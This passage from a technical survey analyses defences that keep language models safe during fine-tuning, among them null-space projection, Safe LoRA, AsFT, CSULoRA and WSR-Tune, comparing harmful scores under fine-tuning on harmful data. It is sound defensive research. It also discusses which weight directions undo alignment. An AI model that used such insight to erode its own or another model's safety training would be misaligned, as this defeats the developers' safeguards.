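On the same task, GuardSpace lowered the harmful score from 30.0% to 3.2% on Qwen-2-7B, while accuracy fell from 66.4% to 65.4%. On Gemma-2-9B, the harmful score fell from 50.0% to 2.8%, and accuracy was 70.2%, about the same as with ordinary LoRA. But the original Gemma model's accuracy was 77.2%, so fine-tuning made it worse at the task with or without protection.

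### When the outputs really stay fixed

As with gradient projection memory, the guarantee extends to the whole network only if every trainable layer satisfies the constraint exactly. If one trainable layer lacks a projector, the inputs to all the layers above it can shift away from the recorded ones, and the projectors in those layers then no longer provide the guarantee.

Even an exact constraint is only guaranteed to preserve the probabilities for the first word of the reply to a recorded prompt. The model feeds each word it writes back in, so after the first word its layers receive inputs that the prompt alone did not produce. The constraint may still protect against much of the harm in practice, since *SafeAnchor* describes current safety training as concentrated in the first few words of a reply. A model that begins with "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse.

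Exact null spaces are also hard to find. GuardSpace builds its projector from 520 prompts. If each has about 15 tokens, they produce 7,800 input vectors, normally more than enough to span the 4,096 input dimensions of most layers in Llama-2-7B. That would leave no room for updates in those layers. GuardSpace does learn its tasks, so its implementation presumably treats very small eigenvalues as zero.

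An approximate null space permits a small change in the protected outputs. If the projector $\Pi$ keeps every eigenvector with an eigenvalue below a threshold $\tau$, the total change over the recorded inputs $x_j$ satisfies

$$\sum_j \lVert \Delta W \Pi x_j \rVert^2 \leq \tau\, \lVert \Delta W \Pi \rVert^2$$

For example, with $\tau = 0.01$ and a projected update of length 3, the squared changes add up to at most 0.09. Doubling the length of the update quadruples this bound. The bound covers one layer with unchanged inputs, and errors in lower layers can cause further changes.

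The larger uncertainty is how the adapter affects new prompts. An unseen input can be split into a part inside the protected subspace and a part outside it, and the constraint does not limit the adapter's effect on the outside part. If the protected subspace contains 95% of the input's energy (its squared length), the outside part still has about 22% of the input's length, and a large update could act on it strongly.

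The experiments suggest that a few hundred prompts cover ordinary harmful requests well. With a projector built from 120 prompts, the harmful score was 24.8%. With more than about 220, it fell to between 4% and 6% and then levelled off, while task accuracy hardly changed. The choice of prompt collection also made little difference. The tests used unseen prompts, so the protection generalised, but to requests of broadly the same kind.

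### Constraining activations as well

In Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, the authors argue that a constraint on weights alone cannot preserve safety. Their method, coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC), also limits changes in activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Ignoring the layer's nonlinearity, the change in its output is approximately

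$$\Delta y \approx W_0 \Delta h + \Delta W h_0$$

where $W_0$ is the original weight matrix and $h_0$ the original input. Projection can make the second term zero, but the first remains if the input changes by $\Delta h$.

This argument is consistent with the exact guarantee. If every trainable matrix obeys the constraint, $\Delta h$ is zero on the recorded prompts. The argument applies when some matrices are unconstrained, the null space is approximate, or the prompt is new. CWAC meets the first condition. Its published algorithm updates the whole model but projects the gradients of only one matrix per layer, the feed-forward block's output matrix. The attention weights can still change the inputs to that matrix.

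For each of these matrices, CWAC records inputs from harmful prompts that the original model refuses and keeps the directions with eigenvalues below a threshold. For activations, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's internal activity as a few active features from a large set. Peng and colleagues train it on about 100 million words or word fragments, 70% from harmful prompts that the model refuses and the rest from web text. During fine-tuning, they run harmful prompts through the model and add a penalty when its safety-related features differ from their original values. This penalty is a soft constraint, unlike the projection.

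The team tested four models on SST-2, AG News and GSM8K. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, CWAC lowered the average harmful score from 52.5% to 10.8% on Llama-2-7B, from 66.0% to 9.8% on Llama-3-8B, from 64.5% to 24.2% on Mistral-7B and from 42.2% to 10.1% on Gemma-2-9B. Average task accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary fine-tuning for all four models. Other methods sometimes had lower harmful scores than CWAC. On AG News, SPPFT, which freezes selected layers, scored 18.2% on Mistral against CWAC's 21.4%. On questions about medical research, mixing safety examples into the data gave Gemma a score of 9.5%, against 12.6% for CWAC.

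The projection and the activation penalty each outperformed most other defences when used alone, and combining them worked best. But the protection weakened considerably with larger updates. As the learning rate rose to 0.0001, CWAC's harmful score increased from 35% to 68%. The score for *AsFT*, a soft constraint by Yang, Zhang and colleagues that is closer to an allowlist, increased from 47% to 82%. An approximate null space would produce this pattern, since its error grows with the length of the update. Leaving some layers unprojected, as CWAC does, would also produce it.

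### As the share of harmful data rises

The table shows harmful scores at different shares of harmful data, with the score for ordinary fine-tuning in brackets. A dash means the experiments did not include that share.

| Harmful share | SafeGrad (Gemma-3-4B, SST-2) | GuardSpace (Llama-2-7B, GSM8K) | CWAC (Llama-2-7B, SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% (34.9%) | 1.2% (40.8%) | 10.5% (72.7%) |
| 10% | 3.9% (51.0%) | 3.6% (56.0%) | 20.0% (78.9%) |
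| 15% | 4.3% (53.0%) | 2.8% (34.0%) | – |
| 20% | 4.4% (54.1%) | 2.4% (60.0%) | 22.6% (74.9%) |
| 25% | 4.2% (53.8%) | – | – |
| 50% | – | – | 30.8% (82.0%) |

SafeGrad's and GuardSpace's scores stayed almost flat between 5% and 50%, while CWAC's nearly tripled. Task accuracy stayed close to 94% for SafeGrad and CWAC, and varied between 22% and 29% for GuardSpace without a clear trend.

The flat line for GuardSpace makes sense because its constraint does not depend on the training data. The adapter cannot respond to the protected part of an input, whatever harmful examples it is trained on. SafeGrad's constraint changes with the gradients, and the safety gradient it adds grows stronger as the model drifts from the original.

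These figures do not show which method is best. AsFT was a baseline in both Llama experiments, but at 20% harmful data its harmful score was 20.8% in the GuardSpace experiment and 43.6% in the CWAC experiment. The training set-ups evidently differed too, since after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-2-7B answered 23.8% of the problems correctly in the GuardSpace experiment and 70.8% in the CWAC experiment.

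### A direction from the model's past

A third kind of list comes from training history. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), Poppi and Lukas propose that the large early phases of training establish a model's dominant behaviour, and that later alignment training moves the model only a short way from it. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, then tends to pull the model back towards that behaviour. They define a reversion direction, $v_{\text{rev}}$, from the aligned model towards a reference point for the earlier behaviour.

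The cosine similarity between the model's drift during fine-tuning and this direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20, so the share of the drift's energy along this direction rose from 18% to 42%. In all 24 comparisons, across several runs and steps, the similarity exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions.

Blocking motion along $v_{\text{rev}}$ reduced harmfulness from 19.0% (±4.0 points) to 8.5% (±1.5 points), with little loss of task performance. The reduction is fairly clear given these uncertainties. Because the intervention changed the outcome, it is better evidence than the correlation alone that $v_{\text{rev}}$ plays a causal role in harmfulness.

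The reversion direction appears to be a pattern of activations, because Poppi and Lukas describe the drift as representational and compare it with random directions in activation space. The "danger direction" of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, is a change in weights. Many different weight updates can produce the same change in activations, so blocking $v_{\text{rev}}$ restricts the combined effect of the updates rather than removing a fixed set of weight directions. This is still a blocklist, since it forbids one measured direction and permits the rest, but the weight projectors described earlier cannot be applied to it directly.

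The block also did more than cancel the drift. At step 100, the cosine similarity with $v_{\text{rev}}$ was 0.65 without the block and −0.21 with it, whereas removing exactly the motion along this direction would have left it at zero. The model therefore ended up slightly further from its earlier behaviour than when fine-tuning began, and this extra movement may explain part of the fall in harmfulness.

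Poppi and Lukas describe $v_{\text{rev}}$ as one cause of early reversion in their set-up, not as the only safety direction. There may be other causes, and the model may behave differently later in training. They also hypothesise that the pull toward reversion exists even when the new data is harmless. Harmful examples could push the model in directions unrelated to reversion, which a block on reversion would not prevent.

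## Permitting only trusted directions

To build an allowlist, a developer has to decide which directions to trust. Most allowlists for safe fine-tuning take them from the alignment difference, which is the weights of an aligned chat model minus those of its base model. Companies such as Meta publish both versions of many open models, so a developer can compute the difference without any safety examples. The reasoning, which is plausible but needs testing, is that alignment training moved the weights in these directions and made the model safer, so further movement in them should do little harm.

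### How Safe LoRA works

Safe LoRA corrects an adapter after training has finished. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, treat each weight matrix separately. They first compute its alignment difference

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

and then a projector onto the space that the columns of $V$ span:

$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

Next they measure how much the projection would change the adapter's update $\Delta W$, using the cosine similarity

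$$\rho = \frac{\langle \Delta W, \hat C \Delta W\rangle}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert\,\lVert \hat C\Delta W\rVert}$$

If $\rho$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, the method replaces the update with $\hat C\Delta W$; otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. A developer can also skip the threshold and project a fixed number of matrices, starting with those with the lowest similarity.

For a true projection, $\rho^2$ is the fraction of the update's energy that the projection keeps. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA therefore projects only matrices with less than about 12% of their update's energy in the trusted subspace. A matrix at 13% keeps its whole update, including the 87% outside that subspace, so Safe LoRA is an allowlist only for the matrices it projects.

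The inverse in $\hat C$ is slow to compute, so the team also proposed a faster form:

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

$\lVert V\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. The main results use $C$, which took 0.009 seconds to compute, compared with 2.2 seconds for $\hat C$.

### The original results

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on several datasets and had GPT-4 grade the model's replies to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.058. For general conversation, the task score is a grade out of 10; for the dialogue data, it is the word overlap with reference summaries.

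| Training data | Harmfulness, LoRA | Harmfulness, Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA | Task score, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.055 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.297 | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Dialogues only | 1.27 | 1.061 | 49.6% | 51.0% |
| Alpaca | 2.25 | 1.09 | 5.06 | 5.62 |

On the mixed dialogue data, a threshold of 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 matrices that had adapters (about 11%). Hsu and colleagues found that this threshold gave the best balance, because projecting more matrices lowered the quality of the summaries. They report that harmfulness fell by more than 2 points at this threshold, but the scores in the table give a fall of 1.3. Mixing a few safety examples into the data worked nearly as well, with a harmfulness score of 1.32.

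Other models needed more correction or benefited less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of its matrices, which lowered its score on the mixed dialogue data from 1.65 to 1.27. On Gemma, Safe LoRA lowered the score only from 3.80 to 2.21, and the model still complied with 32% of harmful requests.

In another test, the team raised the share of harmful data from 10% to 30% to 50%. The unprotected model's score rose from 1.53 to 3.46 to 3.92, while Safe LoRA kept the score between 1.23 and 1.31. However, the number of projected matrices also rose, from 7 to 18 to 34. A developer choosing this number by hand would need some idea of how much of the data was harmful.

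The first row of the table is the most striking result, but it is little evidence of whether $V$ identifies safe directions. The 100 harmful examples teach nothing useful, so the ideal correction deletes the whole update. Safe LoRA projected every matrix in this test and produced a model almost identical to the original on all three measures. Its harmfulness score was 1.055, compared with 1.058 for the original, its conversation grade was 6.34, compared with 6.31, and both models complied with 3.03% of harmful requests.

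### The exact projector should do nothing

In Llama-2-7B, the matrices that Hsu and colleagues trained are square, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. If $V$ is square and invertible, the formula for the exact projector simplifies:

$$V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top = VV^{-1}(V^\top)^{-1}V^\top = I$$

The columns of an invertible matrix span the whole space, so projecting onto that space removes nothing. The similarity $\rho$ would then equal 1 for every matrix, and no threshold below 1 would select any. The difference between two separately trained sets of weights is normally invertible, unless some of its rows or columns are exact linear combinations of others.

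The formula fails in another way for some matrices in Llama-3-8B, which have 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns. For these matrices, $V^\top V$ has 4,096 rows but a rank of at most 1,024, so it has no inverse.

Yet the exact form did change the model. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the model had a harmfulness score of 1.18 and a conversation grade of 5.96, whereas an identity matrix would have left the harmfulness score at 4.66. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. One possible cause is rounding error, because forming $V^\top V$ squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. A ratio of 10,000, for example, becomes 100 million, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to handle accurately, so the computed inverse could be badly wrong. The software might also discard small singular values, which would leave a true projector onto a smaller subspace.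 There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

### The fast form rescales the update

The fast form is not a projection either. Let $p_i$ be the output patterns in the singular value decomposition of $V$, and $\sigma_i$ their singular values, which measure how strongly alignment training used each pattern. Then $C$ multiplies the part of an update along $p_i$ by

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

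A projector would multiply each part of the update by 1 or 0, and rescaling $V$ would not change it. $C$, however, depends on the scale of $V$. If $V$ has singular values of 0.3 and 0.4, its norm is 0.5 and the multipliers in $C$ are 0.18 and 0.32. Making every entry of $V$ ten times larger raises the multipliers to 1.8 and 3.2, so the supposed projection would lengthen the update.

For a square matrix with $n$ rows, the multipliers average $\lVert V\rVert/n$. If $V$ had 4,096 rows and a norm of 4, the average would be about 0.001, and the fast form would shrink most updates almost to zero. This would explain why the model trained on harmful examples ended up so close to the original.

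The similarity test has a related flaw. If an update lies entirely along one output pattern, $C$ changes only its length, so the similarity is 1, even for the pattern that alignment training used least. The test therefore measures how unevenly $C$ rescales an update, not how much of the update lies in directions that alignment training favoured.

A direct check on Safe LoRA is to compare it with shrinking the update by the same amount without changing its direction. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) made this comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a variant of Safe LoRA that divides $VV^\top$ by the largest squared singular value so that no multiplier exceeds 1. Applied to every matrix, the variant reduced the update to 8% of its original length. After one type of harmful fine-tuning, both the variant and shrinking the update to the same length produced refusal rates between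 94% and 98%. In that experiment, the alignment difference had no measurable effect beyond making the update smaller.

That result covers one model and one kind of attack, and Safe LoRA normally corrects only some matrices, so the choice of matrices might still matter. But the original experiments included no such control, nor one that used a random matrix in place of $V$. Hsu and colleagues tried computing $V$ with a chat model they had fine-tuned on harmful examples instead of the base model, and the results were nearly the same. If the correction works mainly by shrinking the update, many choices of $V$ would give similar results.

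### Penalising movement away from the alignment difference

AsFT (anchoring safety in fine-tuning) applies its constraint during training, so the model can look for a permitted solution to the task. Yang and colleagues split each update into a part along the alignment difference and a perpendicular part, and penalise the perpendicular part:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert (I - C_{\text{aligned}})\Delta W\rVert^2$$

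This is a soft allowlist. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 all worked reasonably well, and the main experiments used 1.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Each cell gives the harmful score, with task accuracy in brackets. AlpacaEval tests general instruction following.

| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
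| SST-2 | 48.0% (94.5%) | 11.2% (89.2%) | 6.0% (93.3%) |
| AG News | 17.6% (84.3%) | 5.6% (81.2%) | 4.0% (84.3%) |
| GSM8K | 56.0% (23.8%) | 36.0% (23.6%) | 14.4% (26.0%) |
| AlpacaEval | 20.4% (49.8%) | 5.2% (54.7%) | 3.2% (58.9%) |

AsFT also had lower harmful scores than Safe LoRA on three other models. On AG News, for example, Llama-3-8B's harmful score was 73.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 26.4% with Safe LoRA and 15.2% with AsFT. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the blocklist method GuardSpace did better than AsFT on GSM8K.

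Yang and colleagues also tested a blocklist version for models whose base weights are not public. This version uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers training away from them. Averaged over five dataset sizes, the harmful score was 14.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 9.0% with the blocklist and 3.2% with the allowlist, at nearly the same task accuracy. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of constraint, and it favours the allowlist, but the allowlist also penalises far more of the update.

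### Why AsFT trusts the alignment difference

Unlike Safe LoRA, AsFT includes experiments meant to justify its choice of direction. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting updates and the alignment difference. The similarity averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They concluded that harmful updates lie mainly in the space perpendicular to the alignment difference.

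A cosine of 0.0006 is not unusually small, since two independent random directions in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. The similarity reported for random directions is more surprising, because it is far higher than chance would give. The team also fine-tuned on harmless examples, but the published comparison gives no similarity for those updates, so it cannot show whether the alignment difference separates harmful from harmless training.

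A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed the weights directly. The team moved each model's weights along a chosen direction and recorded how far they moved before the model's safety failed. The distances below are in relative units.

| Direction | Llama-2 | Qwen-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difference | 0.129 | 0.659 | 0.307 |
| Harmful update | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

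All three models tolerated at least 13 times as much movement along the alignment difference. This supports trusting that direction over the range tested, but it doesn't show that every perpendicular direction is unsafe. The earlier research that AsFT builds on found that models also stay safe under moderate movement in random directions, which are almost perpendicular to the alignment difference. Most of the directions AsFT penalises may therefore be harmless.

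An allowlist built on the alignment difference $V$ also permits updates that undo alignment, because any subspace that contains a direction contains its reverse. Subtracting all of $V$ from the chat model gives back the base model, which has none of the chat model's safety training. A half-space constraint could forbid movement in the reverse direction, but neither Safe LoRA nor AsFT uses one.

### How much AsFT really permits

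AsFT's projector uses the same formula as Safe LoRA's exact projector and has the same problem. If the alignment difference is an invertible square matrix, $C_{\text{aligned}}$ is the identity and the penalty is always zero. The penalty clearly had an effect, so the software must compute something other than this formula.

One possibility is that it treats the whole alignment difference as a single vector. The trusted subspace is then one line in a space of millions of dimensions. With a cosine of 0.0006, a harmful update has about 0.00004% of its energy on that line, and the penalty applies to all the rest. Another possibility is that the software uses a fast form like Safe LoRA's, whose multipliers may be close to zero. In both cases the penalty is approximately

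$$\lambda\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2$$

This penalises only the size of the update. It resembles the general penalty that Kaczér and colleagues criticised for restricting every kind of change.

AsFT's ablation fits this explanation. When Yang and colleagues penalised movement along the alignment difference instead, the harmful score stayed high at every strength. They took this as evidence that the choice of direction matters. But penalising any single direction leaves almost all of the update unconstrained, so a random one would probably have given the same result. The ablation also needed a comparison with a plain size penalty of the same strength.

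Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) later retested AsFT in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K without harmful data. AsFT reduced the success rate of attacks from 25.9% to 5.3%, but accuracy fell from 36.2% to 19.7%, which is also consistent with the penalty holding back learning in general. But on Qwen-2.5-7B, AsFT had almost no effect on either measure. The retest used a learning rate six times that of the original experiments, which may explain some of the difference.

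### Shrinking instead of deleting

Like Safe LoRA, *CSULoRA* (closest safe update LoRA; Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) corrects a finished adapter. It keeps only the strongest singular directions of $V$, enough to cover 95% of its energy. These directions span a smaller subspace, so the projector is no longer the identity, which was the problem with the exact projector.

The method applies this on both sides of the matrix. $P_L$ projects onto the output patterns that alignment training used most, and $P_R$ onto the input patterns. Together they split an update into four perpendicular blocks:

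| Block | Output pattern trusted? | Input pattern trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| $P_L\,\Delta W\,P_R$ | Yes | Yes |
| $P_L\,\Delta W\,(I-P_R)$ | Yes | No |
| $(I-P_L)\,\Delta W\,P_R$ | No | Yes |
| $(I-P_L)\,\Delta W\,(I-P_R)$ | No | No |

CSULoRA keeps the fully trusted block unchanged and multiplies every other block $b$ by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_b}, \qquad \lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{trusted}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}$$

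where $E$ is energy. This is the exact solution to a problem that balances staying close to the original update against a penalty on each untrusted block.

Suppose the fully trusted block has an energy of 1, the two partly trusted blocks have 1 each, and the untrusted block has 7. The denominator is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. The partly trusted blocks shrink to 60% of their length and the untrusted block to 18%, so about 19% of the total energy remains. A hard allowlist of only the fully trusted block would keep 10%.

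CSULoRA shrinks a block according to its share of the energy, not any measurement of harm. If the trusted block has an energy of 9 and the untrusted block has 1, the untrusted block keeps 90% of its length, so a small harmful component would pass almost unchanged. An update with no trusted part shrinks to about 5% of its length, even if it is harmless. CSULoRA therefore acts as a strict allowlist on updates that lie mostly outside the trusted subspace and as a loose one on the rest.

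The experiments used 20,000 training examples, of which 5% were unsafe and the rest were exercises in following detailed instructions. The table shows attack success (the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse) and the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

| Method | Attack success, Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval, Llama-3.2-3B | Attack success, Gemma-3-4B | IFEval, Gemma-3-4B |
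|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

On Llama, CSULoRA fully restored refusals and kept about 60% of the improvement in following instructions, while on Gemma it kept all of the improvement. Safe LoRA failed entirely on Llama but worked well on Gemma. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues set Safe LoRA's threshold to 0.5 because 0.35 selected so few matrices that the method had almost no effect. A threshold that works for one model and task can evidently be useless for another.

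These effects are large, but they come from one training run per model, and the team identified refusals by searching replies for common refusal phrases. The experiments also lack a control that shrinks the whole update by the same amount, so they don't show how much of CSULoRA's advantage comes from its choice of directions. The team calls the trusted subspace only a proxy, which may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with other things the model learned.

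Such mixing is likely, because the training that turned the base model into a chat model also taught it to converse and follow instructions. Ponkshe and colleagues found that subspaces which amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour. An alternative is to choose directions by what they represent. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find internal features related to safety, and builds a subspace from them. People can inspect these features, which gives a clearer reason for trust than a subtraction does. The paper proves that this method can recover the right subspace almost exactly, but the proof assumes that each feature has a single meaning. The method also uses the subspace only as a starting point for LoRA in safety training, so later updates can move outside it.

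### Choosing which weights may change

The simplest allowlist is a list of weights or layers that training may change, with everything else frozen. Many fine-tuning runs already have one. Hsu and colleagues added LoRA to only two matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B, so 160 of the 224 large matrices in those layers stayed frozen. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained only the attention matrices. Both teams chose these matrices as an ordinary LoRA setting, not because tests had found them safe to change. Harmful training still raised the harmfulness score to 4.66 in the first study and attack success to 60.6% in the second. Freezing most of a model therefore protects little unless there is a good reason for choosing the trainable part.

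*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) provides such a reason for a different kind of training. It teaches refusals to models that have already learned to reason, and compares how several restrictions affect safety and reasoning. Rank-1 updates gave the best trade-off. Training only the up-projection matrices, which expand a layer's input before further processing, could work better than training the whole feed-forward block. The permitted weights were thus enough to learn refusals without much damage to reasoning, but they may not be safe to train on a customer's data, where the examples might push them in harmful directions.

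Most methods that freeze weights for safety are blocklists rather than allowlists. They find the weights that matter to refusals, freeze those and train all the others. SPPFT, for example, freezes middle layers that tests have linked to safety. MiLoRA takes a similar approach to prevent forgetting. *OPLoRA* (2025) describes it as freezing the strongest singular components of each weight matrix and training only the weak ones. MiLoRA selects the weak components because they seem less important to what the model already knows, not because anyone has tested them for safety.

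Blocklists of individual weights give only partial protection, even when they are long. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B and measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaging over direct requests and three methods of disguising them. The success rate was 53.8% with no weights frozen, 34.0% with 10% frozen, 21.4% with 30% and 18.4% with 50%. Their explanation is that safety depends on combinations of many weights, so changing the unfrozen ones can still damage it.

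### Rotating the weights before freezing them

If safety depends on combinations of weights, a method could freeze the combinations themselves. WSR-Tune, which Kim and colleagues propose, does this by describing each weight matrix in new coordinates. The team runs harmful prompts with refusals through the model, collects the inputs to a layer in a matrix $H$, and computes the perpendicular directions $U$ in which those inputs vary:

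$$HH^\top = U\Sigma U^\top, \qquad \widetilde W = WU$$

Each entry of $\widetilde W$ combines weights from one row of $W$. The method then measures how strongly the safety loss responds to each entry, freezes the top 10% and trains the rest.

Suppose a row has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the frozen direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Training can still change both weights, but only along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which keeps $0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2$ constant. Freezing individual weights would have to fix one and leave the other free. Each row can also have its own frozen directions, whereas gradient projection memory and GuardSpace protect the same input directions in every row.

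WSR-Tune is a blocklist, though it might look like an allowlist because it trains only a chosen set of coordinates. Its measurements identify which coordinates to freeze, and the 90% that may change include every unexamined direction.

That evidence is fairly direct, since the method measures each entry's effect on refusals. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with harmless mathematics data, full fine-tuning gave an attack success rate of 20.8%. WSR-Tune reduced it to 6.9%, while accuracy fell from 41.2% to 39.0%. Freezing the most important weights in the original coordinates, without the rotation, reduced attack success to 9.2%, with an accuracy of 40.4%. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from choosing the weights by their measured importance, and the rotation added a little more.

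Attack success varied little with the share of frozen entries. It was 6.8% with 1% frozen, 6.9% with 10%, 8.1% with 30% and 5.1% with 50%. A few entries might provide most of the protection. But training in rotated coordinates could also change the result by itself, because Adam's steps depend on the choice of coordinates. The team did not report a run with rotated weights and nothing frozen, which would separate the two explanations.

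Kim and colleagues also measured how well the rotation separates safety inputs from mathematics inputs, using new examples of both. In the original coordinates, the frozen entries covered 32% of the energy of safety inputs and 29% of that of mathematics inputs. After rotation, they covered 53% and 36%. The protection became more selective, but the two kinds of input still shared many directions.

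## What each constraint costs in capability

Safe LoRA and AsFT treat the directions that alignment training used as the only safe ones to change. SaLoRA does the reverse and confines updates to directions perpendicular to the model's existing safety features. This is also plausible, because the model's refusals may depend on the directions that alignment training used. Both approaches assume that these directions are specific to safety. If ordinary learning also uses them, an allowlist of them lets harmful updates through, and a blocklist of them removes useful ones.

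### Keeping only the alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues tested both rules on five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they computed the alignment difference and used a singular value decomposition to rank its output patterns by strength. They then fine-tuned one copy of each aligned model on 20,000 math problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers. After training, they projected each update onto the strongest alignment patterns and added the result back to the aligned model.

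The experiment measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K. For harmfulness, GPT-4o-mini graded replies to the harmful requests in AdvBench from 1 (least harmful) to 5. Two controls used the same number of patterns. One picked them at random from the alignment difference, and the other took the strongest patterns of a random matrix.

The table shows the results of keeping half of the patterns, with the random matrix as the control. Each cell gives the accuracy of the copy trained on math, then the harmfulness of the copy trained on harmful answers.

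| Model | Before fine-tuning | Top alignment half | Random half | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% / 2.80 | 25% / 3.51 | 22% / 3.34 | 36% / 4.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% / 1.74 | 26% / 2.61 | 25% / 2.15 | 30% / 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 55% / 1.92 | 53% / 1.74 | 61% / 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% / 1.47 | 65% / 1.81 | 64% / 1.66 | 72% / 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% / 1.30 | 76% / 1.66 | 75% / 1.48 | 81% / 2.12 |

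With the top half kept, the allowlist preserved only 29% to 60% of the improvement in math. It also preserved 44% to 69% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 22% to 43% for the random half. In all five models, the alignment directions let through more harm than random ones did and added one to three more points of accuracy. Chance can move a GSM8K score by about one point, so the accuracy difference is weak evidence for any single model, though accuracy was higher with the alignment directions in all five.

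The kept energy does not explain the difference, because it grew in proportion to the number of patterns kept, at the same rate for all three kinds of subspace and for both math and harmful updates. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes to the top alignment patterns have a large effect on behaviour, whether good or bad.

AsFT found that models tolerate much more movement along the alignment difference than along a harmful update. Ponkshe's results don't rule this out, because AsFT moved the weights along one exact direction, while Ponkshe's subspace contains every combination of the top output patterns, including ones that alignment training never used.

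On the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores varied by only about one point across all the projections, and the models refused no more than about 6% of harmless requests, so the changes in harmfulness did not come from a general loss of ability or from refusing everything. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B found no layer where safety and math separated. The pattern also held in a copy of Llama-3.2-1B trained for safety on pairs of better and worse answers.

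A further test replaced the alignment difference with the change produced by training a base model only on safe answers. This should have isolated safety from general chat training, and the results were similar. But the safety training barely worked, lowering harmfulness from 4.13 to 3.41 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 4.27 to 3.54 on Llama-2-7B, so these subspaces may be poor evidence about a model that is actually safe.

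### Removing the alignment directions

In their second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a more realistic mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data, then removed the top alignment patterns from the resulting update. They report that usefulness and harmfulness fell together as they removed more patterns. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random patterns, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate, so on this evidence blocking the alignment directions is a worse tradeoff than blocking random ones.

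The paper shows these removal results only as curves. Its tables for the mixed data are labeled as keep-only results, and the numbers fit that label. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy is 21% in the 1% column, close to the aligned model's 20%, and 28% in the 99% column, close to the fully fine-tuned model's 30%. If the columns listed the share of patterns removed, accuracy would fall as the percentage rose. The columns also can't list the share left after removal, because the top alignment patterns mostly score at or above the random ones, which contradicts the text's account of removal.

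The tables can be read as keep-only results, which show how much a smaller update achieves by itself. On Llama-2-7B, keeping the top half and keeping a random half both gave 25% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 2.15, which is half of the full update's gain in accuracy and 31% of its rise in harmfulness. The choice of directions therefore contributed nothing to the constraint's apparent selectivity. Shrinking an update also does not reliably remove more of the rise in harmfulness than of the gain in accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B, a random half kept 27% of the rise in harmfulness but only one of the seven points gained in accuracy.

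### Whether harmful and useful updates overlap

Other directions might separate safety from usefulness even if the alignment difference does not contain them. To look for these, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates directly. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be orthonormal bases for the strongest output patterns of two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ patterns. The overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

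The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Two random subspaces with dimensions $k_1$ and $k_2$ in a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$, which is about 1% when the larger subspace has 40 dimensions and $d$ is 4,096.

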